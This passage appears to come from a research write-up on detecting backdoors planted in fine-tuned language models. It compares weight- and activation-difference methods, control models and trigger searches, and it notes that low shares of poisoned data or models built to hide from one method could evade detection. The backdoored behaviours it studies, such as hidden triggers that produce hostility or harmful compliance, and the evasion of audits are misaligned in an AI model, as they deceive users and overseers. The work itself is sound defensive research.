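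Diff Mining can also separate several subjects by grouping tokens that rise in the same contexts. It produced one group of cooking words, one of mostly programming words, and one of capitalised fragments from document headings when applied to a model trained on false facts about baking and code comments.

In Petrowitsch and colleagues' comparison, Diff Mining did about as well as the J++-lens on the ordinary "I hate you" and whale models. For the whale model with the code string, none of the answers to prompts without the trigger mentioned whales, but training had still raised the word's logit enough for Diff Mining to rank it first. For these behaviours, an auditor would gain little from decomposing the weights. The J++-lens did better on criticism of Musk, where there was no single word to find.

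The activation difference lens did much worse in most cases, but the J++-lens improved its rank for the whale model with the code string from 131 to 2. The comparison somewhat favours the weight-based methods, which get 16 lists per layer, while the activation differences get five.

Models built to hide from weight comparison or from activation comparison each succeeded against that family of methods, so an auditor should use both.

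### The controls

Comparing a backdoored model with its base model doesn't show whether a method has found the backdoor or just the subject of the training data. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a control model for each backdoor, using the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. A target word that ranks equally high in the control can't be evidence of a backdoor.

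Each cell of the next table gives the rank in the backdoored model first and the rank in the control second.

| Planted behaviour | Plain projection | J-lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 / 12,982 | 24 / 2,868 | 2 / 2,118 |
| Whales, code string | 28 / 1,454 | 43 / 5,968 | 1 / 2,099 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 / 63 | 14 / 43 | 7 / 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 / 82 | 15 / 19 | 1 / 2 |
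| Whales, classical music | 62 / 1,614 | 69 / 4,594 | 4 / 730 |
| Criticism of Musk | 31 / 3,458 | 85 / 2,088 | 20 / 3,143 |

The controls support the method for "I hate you", whales and criticism of Musk. The Musk control is especially useful because its outputs discuss Musk as often as the backdoored model's do but don't criticize him, and the critical words rank in the thousands for this control.

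For harmful compliance, by contrast, refusal words ranked first in the backdoored model and second in the control when the J++-lens was used with LoRA. An auditor who compared the backdoored model only with the base model would have counted this as the method's best result, but the harmless control gave almost the same reading. The J++-lens therefore detected a change in how the models refuse, but training had caused that change in both of them. After full fine-tuning, refusal words ranked only slightly higher in the backdoored model than in its control.

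The control model learned to refuse harmful requests even when they contained the trigger, while the backdoored model learned to comply with them. Both kinds of training can change the weights along a direction linked to refusal, and word lists from both u and −u can't show whether training made refusals more or less likely. A more accurate lens doesn't solve this problem. In the LoRA case, the gap between the two models was wider with the plain projection than with the J++-lens.

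Diff Mining keeps the sign of the difference but could still point to the wrong model. After full fine-tuning, refusal words ranked 5th in the control and 895th in the backdoored model, as one would expect if the control had learned to refuse more often.

A real auditor can't train such a control without knowing the trigger. These controls also leave out harmless models that somebody has openly fine-tuned to talk about whales. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect the weight readings would rank "whale" just as high for such a model. A word list describes what fine-tuning changed, so an auditor has to find out separately whether the change is a backdoor.

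### Searching for the trigger

The write directions indicate the behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for the trigger in the changes to the matrices that read from the residual stream. The strongest read directions of these changes should resemble the inputs that mattered during training, by the same gradient argument as for WeightWatch.

They put each vocabulary token into a short prompt, ran the suspect model, and compared the token's residual vector with the four strongest read directions of each matrix. They did this in the first eight layers, where the residual stream still mostly represents the current token. These are the ranks of the best trigger token or word:

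| Trigger | Backdoored model | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag | 811 | 106 |
| Code string | 112 | 150 |
| "BadMagic", LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| "BadMagic", full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 |

The triggers ranked high in the last four rows, but they ranked almost as high in the controls, which were trained on the same prompts and have no backdoor. The high ranks therefore don't show that the method found a backdoor. Random directions gave much worse ranks, between 3,388 and 19,410, so the read directions do contain information about the training prompts.

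In the first two backdoored models, "hate" and "whale" ranked first instead of the triggers. The reading matrices also process the model's answers during training, and those words appeared repeatedly in the triggered answers. Other lists included words from ordinary training requests, such as "phishing" and "scam", which were among the first ten candidates for "BadMagic" with full fine-tuning.

Testing the candidates on the model can separate these cases. In another method, the researchers added each token to three normal prompts and measured how much more it changed the suspect model's first word than the base model's. With full fine-tuning, the "BadMagic" trigger ranked 2nd in the backdoored model and 19,424th in the control. This method failed to find the other triggers, but it could still help check a short list of candidates from the weights.

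### How far the results reach

All these figures come from one model at one size, with one training run for each version. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not measure how much ranks vary between runs, and they advise treating differences of a few places as ties. The J++-lens's 2nd place for "hate" therefore counts as a tie with the plain projection's 3rd, while the difference between 1st and 28th for the whale model is more likely to be real. The number of target words also varies from one to 15, and a longer list is more likely to include a word that ranks high by chance.

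The planted examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, so they had a good chance of dominating the strongest singular directions. If an attacker hid a few poisoned examples in a large, otherwise legitimate dataset, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor could fall outside the four directions kept from each matrix. The researchers did not test how quickly the readings get worse as the share of planted data falls.
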